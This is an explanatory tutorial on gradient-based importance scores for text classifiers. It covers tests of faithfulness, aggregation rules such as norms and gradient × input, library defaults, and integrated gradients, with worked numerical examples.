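# Gradient-based importance scores for text classifiers: how to compute them and how to choose among them

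## What an importance score is and how its faithfulness can be tested

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a film review as positive or negative, a forum comment as toxic or acceptable, or a newsgroup post as being about electronics or medicine. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. A developer cannot tell from inspecting those numbers why the classifier labelled a particular review positive.

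An attribution score is one number per token (a word or a piece of a word) that estimates how important the token was for a given prediction. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights over the text, and developers want them mostly for debugging. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions sentiment classifiers that learned to ignore most of a film review whenever it contained an explicit rating such as "7 / 10". A good attribution method would rank the rating's tokens highest. But methods disagree. In one of the paper's example sentences, one common method ranked the token "eastwood" first, two others ranked it last and a fourth ranked it somewhere in the middle.

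### From a review to a probability

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens. The review "A superb film, never dull." becomes seven tokens: five words and two punctuation marks. A rarer word may become several tokens, because the classifier's vocabulary is limited. The classifier then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers that represents the token at the classifier's input.

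The network turns this list of embeddings into a single vector *h* for the whole text. Three kinds of network recur in this literature, and each computes *h* differently. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and pools the results. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the tokens in order and updates a memory vector, using learned gates to control what stays in it. A transformer, such as BERT, is a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens to its left and right.

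*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The smaller one, BERT-base, has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and *d* = 768. Its vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens, and each input embedding is the sum of three learned vectors, one each for the token, its position and its text segment. BERT puts a special classification token in front of every text, and the final vector at that position serves as *h*.

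The last layer converts *h* into one logit per class, a raw score without fixed bounds:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the learned weights and bias of class *k*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the review gets a logit of 1.9 for "positive" and −1.0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is about 0.95. Some two-class models have only one logit, $s$, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

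### What the gradient measures

Every step from embedding to logit is a differentiable function, so one can ask how the logit would respond if a single entry of a single embedding moved a little. Write $e_{t,i}$ for entry *i* of the embedding of token *t*. The partial derivative

$$g_{t,i} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{t,i}}$$

is the change in the logit per unit of change in that entry, for very small changes. If the derivative for the twelfth entry of "superb" is 0.3, raising that entry by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. The gradient for a token is the vector of all *d* such derivatives, and for a small shift δ of the whole embedding it predicts the new logit as

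$$s(e_t + \delta) \approx s(e_t) + \sum_i g_{t,i}\,\delta_i$$

One backward pass through the network, as in training, computes the derivatives for every token. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) interprets the words with large derivatives as those that need to change least to change the class score most. One can differentiate the probability $p_k$ instead of the logit. Since $p_k$ depends on the logits of all classes, its gradient mixes evidence for class $k$ with evidence against the other classes.

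The gradient is hard to use as an explanation because it contains so many numbers. BERT-base gives 768 for "superb", another 768 for "film", and 5,376 for all seven tokens of the review. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used 60-dimensional embeddings and plotted every value. Their picture of "I hate the movie" gives each word a strip of 60 coloured cells, and the strip for "hate" stands out. That works for a four-word sentence, but for anything longer a reader wants one number per token. An aggregation rule therefore has to reduce each token's *d* derivatives to one attribution score, and the choice of rule matters a good deal.

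Li and colleagues also found a limitation that no aggregation rule removes. They gave a simple recurrent network (a forerunner of the LSTM that has no gates) the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The derivatives were large for the second clause and small for "I hate the movie", yet the network classified the sentence as very negative. Given only the second clause, it confidently predicted "positive", so the first clause must have caused the negative prediction. A derivative measures how a small change to a word would affect the output, which can differ from what the word contributed to it, especially in a highly nonlinear network.

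### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation, such as an attribution score, plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They criticize many papers for conflating the two.

The surname "Kolstad" shows how they come apart. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained classifiers on 20 newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic. The name appears 13 times in the collection, and 11 of those appearances are in the electronics group, presumably because a man called Joel Kolstad posted there often. For one of his posts, an attribution method that passes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer marked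 "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics in a CNN. A human annotator, who had marked the relevant words of the same post, left the name out. As an account of what the post is about, a highlight on the surname is silly. As an account of the model it is probably right. ("Probably" is also the word that Poerner and colleagues use: their evidence is the word count and the output of an attribution method, and they did not test separately whether the CNN relied on the name.)

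A more recent case comes from law. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then extracted the passages that supposedly drove the predictions. One technique, MaRC, did far better than random selection on two standard faithfulness measures. But a legal expert who saw only the extracted passages judged that in seven of ten cases they neither supported the outcome nor were sufficient to reach it. For a second technique, ISR, this was true in nine of ten. Many of the passages were meaningless fragments, such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. This is a small sample, with ten cases and one expert judging them, and MaRC's high scores are partly due to its design, since it searches directly for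 passages that do well on properties like those being measured. Still, the gap between the scores and the expert's judgment is large, and that judgment alone probably cannot settle whether the model used the fragments.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users do their work better does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would show how the model made its predictions. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in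 some settings, such as when a judge assumes that the highlighted words are what the model actually based its prediction of reoffending on.

They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, not as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input where it doesn't match the model, and such inputs are easy to find for any given method. It would be more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Most experiments on gradient scores make graded comparisons of this kind.

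### Four families of test

Many tests delete or mask tokens. If the prediction depends mainly on the top-scored words, removing them should lower the predicted probability, and removing the low-scored words should barely change it. These tests rest on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg note but do not endorse. The phrase "never dull" violates this assumption because the effect of "dull" depends on "never". Deletion also leaves broken text unlike the text the model was trained on, so a fall in probability may have little to do with the importance of the missing word.

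Another approach is to plant words that decide the label. Bastings and colleagues inserted invented tokens into part of the training data and set the labels of those examples according to the tokens. To confirm that the trained model relied on the tokens, they required it to reach nearly 100% accuracy on test texts whose labels followed from them, and required a model trained on the original data to perform at chance on the same texts. An attribution method does well if it ranks the planted tokens first. Unlike removal tests, this gives the experimenter something close to a correct answer, but only for planted words, which are cleaner than most of the cues a model picks up from real text. Poerner and colleagues obtained a looser kind of ground truth without planting anything. They joined sentences from documents of different classes and checked whether the top-scored word came from a document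 of the predicted class.

Tests on related inputs assume that a model which gives similar answers to similar texts probably reaches them in similar ways, so its attribution scores for those texts should be similar too. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) gave a multilingual classifier the same sentences in English and in another language, matched the words across the two, and measured how well their scores correlated. The test deletes no words, so the inputs stay natural. But consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a method that gave every noun a high score regardless of the model would be fairly consistent across translations and reveal nothing about the model.

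The oldest check is to compare the scores with words that people have highlighted. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with such highlights, on tasks from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. One of its measures is the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 when every highlighted token outranks every other token. This comparison tests plausibility, so a method would lose points for correctly showing that the classifier used "Kolstad".

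### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues also defined the two removal measures that the field still uses. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the set of top-scored tokens, often called the rationale. The class stays fixed while the text changes. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

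$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the top-scored tokens and *p*(*r*) is the probability when only those tokens remain. High comprehensiveness is good, since it means that the prediction suffered without the tokens. Low sufficiency is good, since it means that the tokens alone nearly reproduce the prediction. (The name misleads: a sufficiency of 0.5 is bad.) Either measure can be negative, if the model grows more confident after the change.

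Return to "A superb film, never dull.", with its probability of 0.95, and suppose that one method ranks "never" first while another ranks "superb" first. Each rationale consists of that one token. The probabilities after deletion are invented for illustration:

| Top-scored token | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
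| superb | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Without "never", the review calls the film dull, so the probability drops sharply, but "never" on its own gives almost no information about a film. "Superb" would be enough to support the prediction on its own, but the rest of the review also supports it without that word. The first method therefore does better on comprehensiveness and the second on sufficiency.

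Both measures need a cut-off for what counts as top-scored. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset, or averaged results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Later "soft" versions, which *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies to hate-speech detection, avoid the cut-off by perturbing tokens according to their weights.

DeYoung and colleagues used the averaged measures to compare several scores, including attention weights and LIME, on one BERT-based classifier of film reviews. Attention weights are the weights the model uses to combine its token vectors. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output on many altered copies of the text.

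| Score | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Simple gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, and LIME was the most faithful by both removal measures. Attention had the best agreement on only five of the seven datasets, though. On the other two, LIME came first in agreement and both removal measures.

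The random row provides a baseline for comparison. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that researchers use sufficiency only to rank methods against each other, and that a high or low value has no clear meaning by itself. In the ERASER results, for example, LIME had the best sufficiency on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but its value of 0.389 was worse than the value for random scores on film reviews.

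*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) addresses what to do when the measures disagree, as they do over "never" and "superb". It proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how the output changes under small or large perturbations of the input. The paper argues that none of the three is the true measure of faithfulness. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of scores could mean that the prediction depended on these words, that these words would have been enough, or that the output will change by a specific amount if the input changes. The test should match whichever of these claims the user will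 rely on.

The full gradient is almost perfect by the infidelity measure when the perturbations are small enough, because a derivative predicts the effect of small changes. But deleting a word is a large change, and the gradient is not guaranteed to predict its effect well.

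## Ways to turn a gradient into one number per word

Researchers commonly use five rules to reduce a token's *d* derivatives to one attribution score. In the formulas below, $g_i$ is entry *i* of the token's gradient and $e_i$ is the matching entry of its embedding.

| Rule | Formula | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i g_i$ | yes |
| L1 norm | $\sum_i \lvert g_i \rvert$ | no |
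| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$ | no |
| Gradient × input | $\sum_i g_i e_i$ | yes |
| Product norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i e_i)^2}$ | no |

Some programs sum the signed gradient instead of averaging it. This doesn't change the ranking of tokens, since *d* is the same for every token.

Each rule describes the effect of a different change to the embedding. A small shift δ changes the logit by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If every entry rises by the same small amount ε, the logit changes by ε times the sum of the gradient's entries, which is *d* times the signed mean. If each entry instead moves by ε in whichever direction raises the logit, the logit rises by ε times the L1 norm. If the whole embedding moves a distance ε in the direction that raises the logit fastest, the rise is ε times the L2 norm. Gradient × input describes scaling the embedding, so shrinking it by 1% lowers the logit by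 about 1% of the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

One way to understand the product norm, which doesn't match any single shift of the embedding, is through random error. If each entry of the embedding is off by about 1%, independently of the others, the logit will typically be off by about 1% of the product norm.

### An example with three words

Suppose a toy classifier has embeddings with three entries, and the output is the logit for "negative". A review contains the words "dull", "film" and "the", with these invented values:

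| | dull | film | the | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −2, −1) | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | |
| Gradient | (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (−0.5, −0.1, 0.3) | |
| Signed mean | (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.9)/3 = 0 | (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2 | (−0.5 − 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = −0.1 | film, dull, the |
| L1 norm | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9 | dull, the, film |
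| L2 norm | √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.81) = 1.12 | √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.35 | √(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.59 | dull, the, film |
| Entry-by-entry product | (0.6, −0.6, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | (−0.5, −0.1, 0) | |
| Gradient × input | 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2 | −0.5 − 0.1 + 0 = −0.6 | film, dull, the |
| Product norm | √(0.36 + 0.36 + 0.81) = 1.24 | √(0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.75 | √(0.25 + 0.01 + 0) = 0.51 | dull, film, the |

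The same gradients give three different rankings. The signed mean for "dull" is exactly zero because the positive and negative entries of its gradient cancel, even though "dull" has by far the largest gradient of the three words. The norms avoid this cancellation, but they rank "the" above "film" and don't show that gradient × input is negative for "the".

Gradient × input is a dot product, so it equals the length of the gradient times the length of the embedding times the cosine of the angle between them. "Film" comes first under this score because, although its gradient is short (0.35), its embedding is long (3.74) and points in nearly the same direction (cosine 0.93). For "dull", the gradient's length is 1.12, the embedding's length is 2.45 and the cosine is 0.33. The product norm moves "dull" back to first place because its products of 0.6 and −0.6 cancel in the dot product but both add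 to the norm.

The signed mean has a more basic problem than cancellation, which is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of sign in the embeddings. Suppose we flipped the sign of the third entry of every embedding and changed the next layer to flip it back. The classifier would give identical predictions on every text, but the third entry of every gradient would flip too. The signed means would become 0.6 for "dull", 0.07 for "film" and −0.3 for "the", putting "dull" first. The other four rules would give the same scores as before. Training doesn't favour either sign convention, so it is hard to see how the signed mean of a raw gradient could be informative about the model. Bastings and colleagues found that earlier work on discovering flaws in training data had used it, but it did poorly in their own tests on BERT.

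### Where the rules came from

The dot product came first in this line of work. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, wanted to pick out the most telling sentences of a film review. They borrowed a technique from image recognition, where researchers differentiate the output with respect to each pixel. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but a word is a choice from a fixed vocabulary. To get around this, they represented each word by a one-hot vector *x*, which has one entry per vocabulary word, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else. Looking up an embedding then amounts to multiplying a matrix *W*, whose columns are the embeddings of all the words, by *x*. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the entry for word *j* is

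$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i} W_{ij} = g \cdot w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the embedding of word *j*. For the word that actually stands in the text, this is gradient × input. Denil and colleagues then took the absolute value, so that strong evidence against a class ranked as high as strong evidence for it.

They scored whole sentences in the same way, using the vector that their CNN computed for each sentence. To check the result, they trained a separate, simpler classifier on full reviews and tested it on extracts. Its accuracy was 82.8% on extracts of up to a fifth of the sentences, chosen by score, compared with 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on sentences chosen at random. So the high-scoring sentences did carry the sentiment. The experiment doesn't show that the CNN itself relied on them, because a different classifier made the predictions.

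Li and colleagues plotted the absolute derivative for each entry of a word's vector separately in their sentiment heat maps, as in the "I hate the movie" example. They averaged the derivatives only for another model, which was built to reproduce its input sentence, because its word vectors had 1,000 entries, too many to plot individually.

*Ask the GRU* (2016), a paper on recommending scientific papers to users from their abstracts, scores each word by the norm of the whole gradient with respect to the word's embedding. The paper notes that a derivative with respect to the word's index in the vocabulary would make no sense, since the index is discrete. Its formula doesn't specify which norm, but Poerner and colleagues took it to be L2, which is what the notation usually means. In the paper's example abstract, phrases such as "maximum likelihood" scored highest, while punctuation and common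 function words scored low.

Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, used the L2 norm on a sentiment classifier, a CNN with 50-dimensional embeddings that reached 89.2% accuracy on film reviews from IMDB. The reasoning was that the norm approximates the steepness of the slope, so the word with the steepest slope affects the prediction the most. Most of the top-ranked words looked sensible, but some of the examples also illustrate the rule's limits:

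- In one negative review, which contained the phrase "becomes painfully dull", all three of those words were among the top four. The CNN's filters covered three words at a time, and Hechtlinger concluded that "dull" was affecting the prediction from all three positions in the filter.
- In another sentence the word with the largest gradient was "ape", from "ape was outstanding". Hechtlinger thought that "was outstanding" probably explained it.
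- "Unconvincing" was among the top four words of a positive review. A norm cannot show whether the word counted for or against that prediction.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A norm measures how strongly the output would react if the word's embedding changed. Gradient × input estimates how much the word, as it stands, added to the output. The clearest illustration is a financial one from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A linear model predicts the capital that two investments will yield in ten years:

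$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would add more to the total if it went into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the $115,000 total and the second contributes $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second contribution, which must be a slip, since its own total requires $10,000.) The rankings by derivative and by contribution are opposite, but both are correct, since one measures the effect of adding a dollar and the other measures how much of the total came from each investment.

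Ancona and colleagues call methods of the first kind local and methods of the second kind global. Local scores help find small changes to an input that would disrupt the output, as an attacker might want to do. Global scores describe the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline, which Ancona and colleagues argue is usually what people want from an explanation. They also left absolute gradients out of their experiments because these cannot separate positive evidence from negative.

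Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, brought the distinction into work on text, under the names "sensitivity" and "saliency". They point out that a model can be sensitive at some position in a text, but whether the word there mattered for the prediction also depends on its actual embedding. The names can cause confusion because Bastings and Filippova use "saliency" to mean contribution, while Li and colleagues and much of the software use it for absolute derivatives, which measure sensitivity.

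In the three-word example, moving each embedding by 0.1 in its steepest direction would raise the logit by about 0.11 for "dull", 0.06 for "the" and 0.03 for "film". Those are sensitivities. Replacing the embedding with zeros would lower the logit by about 1.2 for "film" and 0.9 for "dull", and would raise it by about 0.6 for "the". Those are contributions, and they are estimates. They would be exact if the logit were a linear function of the embedding all the way down to zero, but gradient × input uses only the slope at the starting point. (Integrated gradients, the subject of the next section, averages slopes along the way.)

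Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, defined a word's importance as the fall in the predicted probability when the word is left out. Computing this for *n* words takes *n* extra runs of the model. They used gradient × input as a substitute, which needs one forward and one backward pass for the whole text, and state that it selected the same words for removal as the exhaustive search did. This supports the substitute only for the bottom of the ranking, because their procedure removed the *least* important word at each step. Their models also predate BERT. Gradient × input doesn't quite correspond to leaving a word out, because it estimates the effect of replacing the word's vector with zeros, whereas omission also moves every later word forward by one position.

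The analogy with investments also has a weak point. Zero dollars is a meaningful amount, but a vector of zeros is not a word and need not represent the absence of one. Suppose we added 1 to the first entry of every embedding and subtracted it again in the next layer. The predictions, the gradients and their norms would stay the same, but gradient × input would become 1.5 for "dull", 1.4 for "film" and −1.1 for "the", which puts "dull" first. Gradient × input therefore depends on where the zero point of the embedding space lies.

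The norms have a different weakness because they depend on units. If the first entry of every embedding were ten times as large, and the next layer divided it by ten, the first entry of every gradient would shrink to a tenth and the norms would change. Gradient × input and the product norm would stay the same. This rescaling is like switching one investment from dollars to cents in the investment example.

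These arguments favour gradient × input for measuring what a word contributed, but they aren't conclusive. Experiments haven't settled the question in its favour either, since plain norms did much better at finding planted words in BERT.

### Labels that mean the same thing, and labels that don't

Papers describe these rules in inconsistent ways, and two identities remove much of the confusion:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \lvert g_i \rvert = \frac{\text{L1 norm}}{d} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_i g_i e_i = \frac{g \cdot e}{d}$$

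The mean of the absolute derivatives is the L1 norm divided by *d*, and the mean of the entry-by-entry product is the gradient × input score divided by *d*. For "dull" these are 1.8/3 = 0.6 and 0.9/3 = 0.3. Because *d* is the same for every token, each mean ranks the tokens in the same order as the undivided score.

"Mean" can therefore refer to three rules: the signed mean if the averaged numbers are raw derivatives, the L1 norm if they are absolute derivatives, and gradient × input if they are products of gradient and input. Similarly, "L2" can refer to the length of the gradient or the length of the product. Zaman and Belinkov, for example, apply both a mean and an L2 norm to the output of two methods from a software library: Saliency, which returns absolute derivatives, and InputXGradient, which returns the entry-by-entry products.

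| Label | Used by | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grad, mean | Bastings and colleagues | signed mean |
| Saliency, mean | Zaman and Belinkov | L1 norm |
| Saliency, L2 | Zaman and Belinkov | L2 norm |
| Grad, L2 | Bastings and colleagues; Poerner and colleagues | L2 norm |
| GxI | Bastings and colleagues | gradient × input |
| Grad, dot | Poerner and colleagues | gradient × input |
| InputXGradient, mean | Zaman and Belinkov | gradient × input |
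| InputXGradient, L2 | Zaman and Belinkov | product norm |

The two entries labelled "mean" at the top of the table are the easiest to mix up, but they are different rules. One is the signed mean, and the other, the mean of Saliency, is really the L1 norm. The papers therefore don't contradict each other, even though the signed mean did badly in one and the mean of Saliency did about as well as the L2 norm in the other.

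The L1 and L2 norms often rank tokens the same way, but the rankings can differ when one token's gradient is concentrated in a few entries and another's is spread out. For example, the gradient (1, 0, 0) has L1 and L2 norms of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has an L1 norm of 1.5 and an L2 norm of 0.87. The spread-out gradient therefore scores higher under the L1 norm but lower under the L2 norm.

### Which output to differentiate

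So far the output has been a logit, but researchers also differentiate the probability or the training loss. For a two-class model with a single logit $s$ and probability $p = \sigma(s)$, where σ is the sigmoid function, the choice matters little. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla s \qquad\qquad \nabla(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,\nabla s$$

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the embeddings and −log *p* is the usual loss when the class in question is the correct one. Each output multiplies the logit's gradient by a single number, which is the same for every token in the text. With *p* = 0.95, the factor is 0.0475 for the probability and −0.05 for the loss. The rankings by L1, L2 and product norm cannot change. Rankings by signed mean and gradient × input stay the same for the probability and reverse for the loss, because a word that supports the correct class lowers the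 loss.

Bastings and colleagues used models of this kind and report no large difference between logits and probabilities for gradient norms and gradient × input. This is expected, because switching from logits to probabilities multiplies every word's score by the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*). Their precision figures for the signed mean on BERT did differ slightly between the two, by up to 0.04. These should be identical in exact arithmetic, so the difference may come from rounding, because *p*(1 − *p*) is extremely small when the model is almost certain. The equivalence doesn't hold for integrated gradients, since the factor changes from step to step along the path.

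Denil and colleagues deliberately differentiated the loss for the wrong class to make the loss as large as possible. The same calculation helps explain this choice. In a single-logit model, the factor is then *p*, or 0.95 in the example, which is 19 times the size of the factor for the correct class. The sign is now positive, but the ranking of words by absolute value is the same.

With one logit per class, the output can change the ranking. For the softmax function,

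$$\nabla p_k = p_k\Big(\nabla s_k - \sum_j p_j\,\nabla s_j\Big)$$

The term in brackets compares the gradient for class *k* with the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that "film" has the gradient (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for both the "negative" and the "positive" logit. Its L2 norm is 0.35 if we differentiate one logit but zero if we differentiate the probability, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zero is the better score for explaining why the model chose "negative" over "positive". Bastings and colleagues mention this argument for probabilities, namely that they reflect how much a word matters for one class relative to the others.

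The gradients of probabilities shrink as the model becomes more certain. This does no harm within one text, but averaging a word's scores over many texts gives most of the weight to the texts on which the model was uncertain. With two classes, differentiating the difference between their logits avoids the shrinking and still compares the classes.

Using the loss also requires the correct label, which is available for labelled test data but not for inputs to a deployed classifier. When the model is wrong, the loss is for a different class from the one it predicted. Zaman and Belinkov compared the loss with the score of the top prediction in their translation test. For the L1, L2 and product norms, the average correlation changed by less than 0.001. For gradient × input it rose from 0.059 to 0.076, which is still close to zero. Papers aren't always clear about which output they used. Li and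 colleagues define their scores as derivatives of the correct class's score, but refer to the derivative of the loss when they present their results.

Signed scores also require specifying which class a positive score supports. In a single-logit model, switching the class from "positive" to "negative" reverses every sign, and so the whole ranking. Bastings and colleagues had to reverse some rankings for this reason, so that high scores always meant support for the predicted class.

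### Joining word pieces

Tokenizers split rarer words, so a reader who wants one score per word needs a second rule. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "unfunny" into "un", "fun" and "ny", with L2 norms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the same review contains "superb" as a single token with a norm of 0.6. These are some of the ways to score "unfunny":

| Joining rule | Score of "unfunny" | Higher-ranked word |
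|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0 | unfunny |
| Norm of all three gradients joined end to end | √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62 | unfunny |
| Maximum | 0.5 | superb |
| Mean | 1.0/3 = 0.33 | superb |

For gradient × input, summing the token scores preserves their meaning, while averaging does not. A single token's score is a linear estimate of the effect of setting its embedding to zero, and the sum of the three scores is the same kind of estimate for setting all three embeddings to zero at once.

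For norms, it is less clear how to combine a word's pieces. Joining their gradients end to end and taking the norm of the result preserves the definition of the L2 norm, and for the L1 norm it gives the same result as adding the pieces' scores. But norms are never negative, so whether the pieces are joined or added, an extra piece can raise a word's score but never lower it. Rare words have more pieces, so they tend to rank higher whether or not the model relies on them. The mean has the opposite bias, because an uninformative ending lowers the whole word's score. The maximum avoids both biases but ignores every piece except the highest-scoring one.

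Zaman and Belinkov faced a similar problem when one English word corresponded to several words in another language. They added the scores, so "8pm" was compared with the total for the German "20" and "Uhr". Bastings and colleagues avoided the issue for their planted words by adding each one to the vocabulary as a single token, so their results don't show which joining rule is best. Comparing scores with words that people have highlighted requires a joining rule, and a paper that reports such a comparison should state which rule it used.

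### What the software computes

Many researchers compute their scores with a library, so the library's defaults affect how the scores are aggregated. Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch, provides the Saliency and InputXGradient methods. Saliency takes the absolute value of each derivative by default. Both methods return *d* numbers per token and leave the user to reduce them to one. The product norm probably came into use because researchers took the L2 norm of whatever Captum returned, which gives the L2 norm of the gradient for Saliency and the product norm for InputXGradient.

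The ferret library, which explains and evaluates text classifiers, builds on Captum. Its gradient explainer differentiates the logit, calls InputXGradient by default, and adds up the *d* numbers for each token to get gradient × input. If the user switches off the multiplication by the input, ferret calls Saliency instead. Saliency returns absolute values, so their sum is the L1 norm rather than a signed sum, although the output is labeled only "Gradient". The explainer scores the class with index 1 unless the user chooses another, whatever the model predicted. It returns one score per token, including the special tokens that BERT adds to every text, and does not join word pieces.

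*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent framework for comparing eight attribution methods on transformer classifiers, including Saliency and gradient × input. The gradient-based methods use Captum and ferret, according to the paper, which doesn't specify how the framework reduces *d* numbers to one. It describes Saliency as calculating "raw gradients", which could suggest signed values, whereas Captum returns absolute values by default. If the framework keeps that default and sums the entries as ferret does, its Saliency scores are L1 norms.

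The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), a browser interface for inspecting models, lists the two kinds of score under separate names. When Bastings and colleagues used it on the sentence in which methods disagreed about "eastwood", the word ranked first by L2 norm and last by gradient × input.

A user who isn't sure what a toolkit computes can find out by scoring a single sentence. Any negative score rules out all three norms. If every score is positive, the user can get the gradient and embedding of a few tokens, calculate the five formulas by hand as in the three-word example, and see which one reproduces the toolkit's ranking.

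## Integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME

A gradient describes how the output changes very close to the actual text, so it can miss a word whose effect has already reached its limit. The standard example has a single number as its input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

This function rises with *x* until *x* = 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 its value is 1 and its derivative is 0, so all five aggregation rules give a score of 0, even though reducing *x* from 2 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example to argue for a requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the two outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

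When only the final probability of a single-logit classifier saturates, the ranking of words stays the same. Units inside the network can change the ranking because they can saturate for some words and not for others.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients start from a baseline, an input that stands for missing information, and move in a straight line to the actual text. The method averages the gradient over the whole line and multiplies it by the distance travelled. With *e* for the text's embeddings and *b* for the baseline's, the value for entry *i* of token *t* is

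$$\text{IG}_{t,i} = (e_{t,i} - b_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{t,i}}\big(b + \alpha(e - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals *f*(2) − *f*(0). In a notebook for a Stanford course, Potts (2022) ran Captum on this function and got 0 from gradient × input and 1 from integrated gradients.

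In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over *m* points:

$$\text{IG}_{t,i} \approx (e_{t,i} - b_{t,i}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{t,i}}\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(e - b)\Big)$$

Five steps give 0.8 in the example and 25 steps give 0.96. A single step from a baseline of zeros gives gradient × input, before the sum over entries. (Anyone copying Potts's short reimplementation should note that it misplaces a bracket in the interpolation, which makes it correct only for a zero baseline.)

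The values add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline:

$$\sum_t \sum_i \text{IG}_{t,i} = s(e) - s(b)$$

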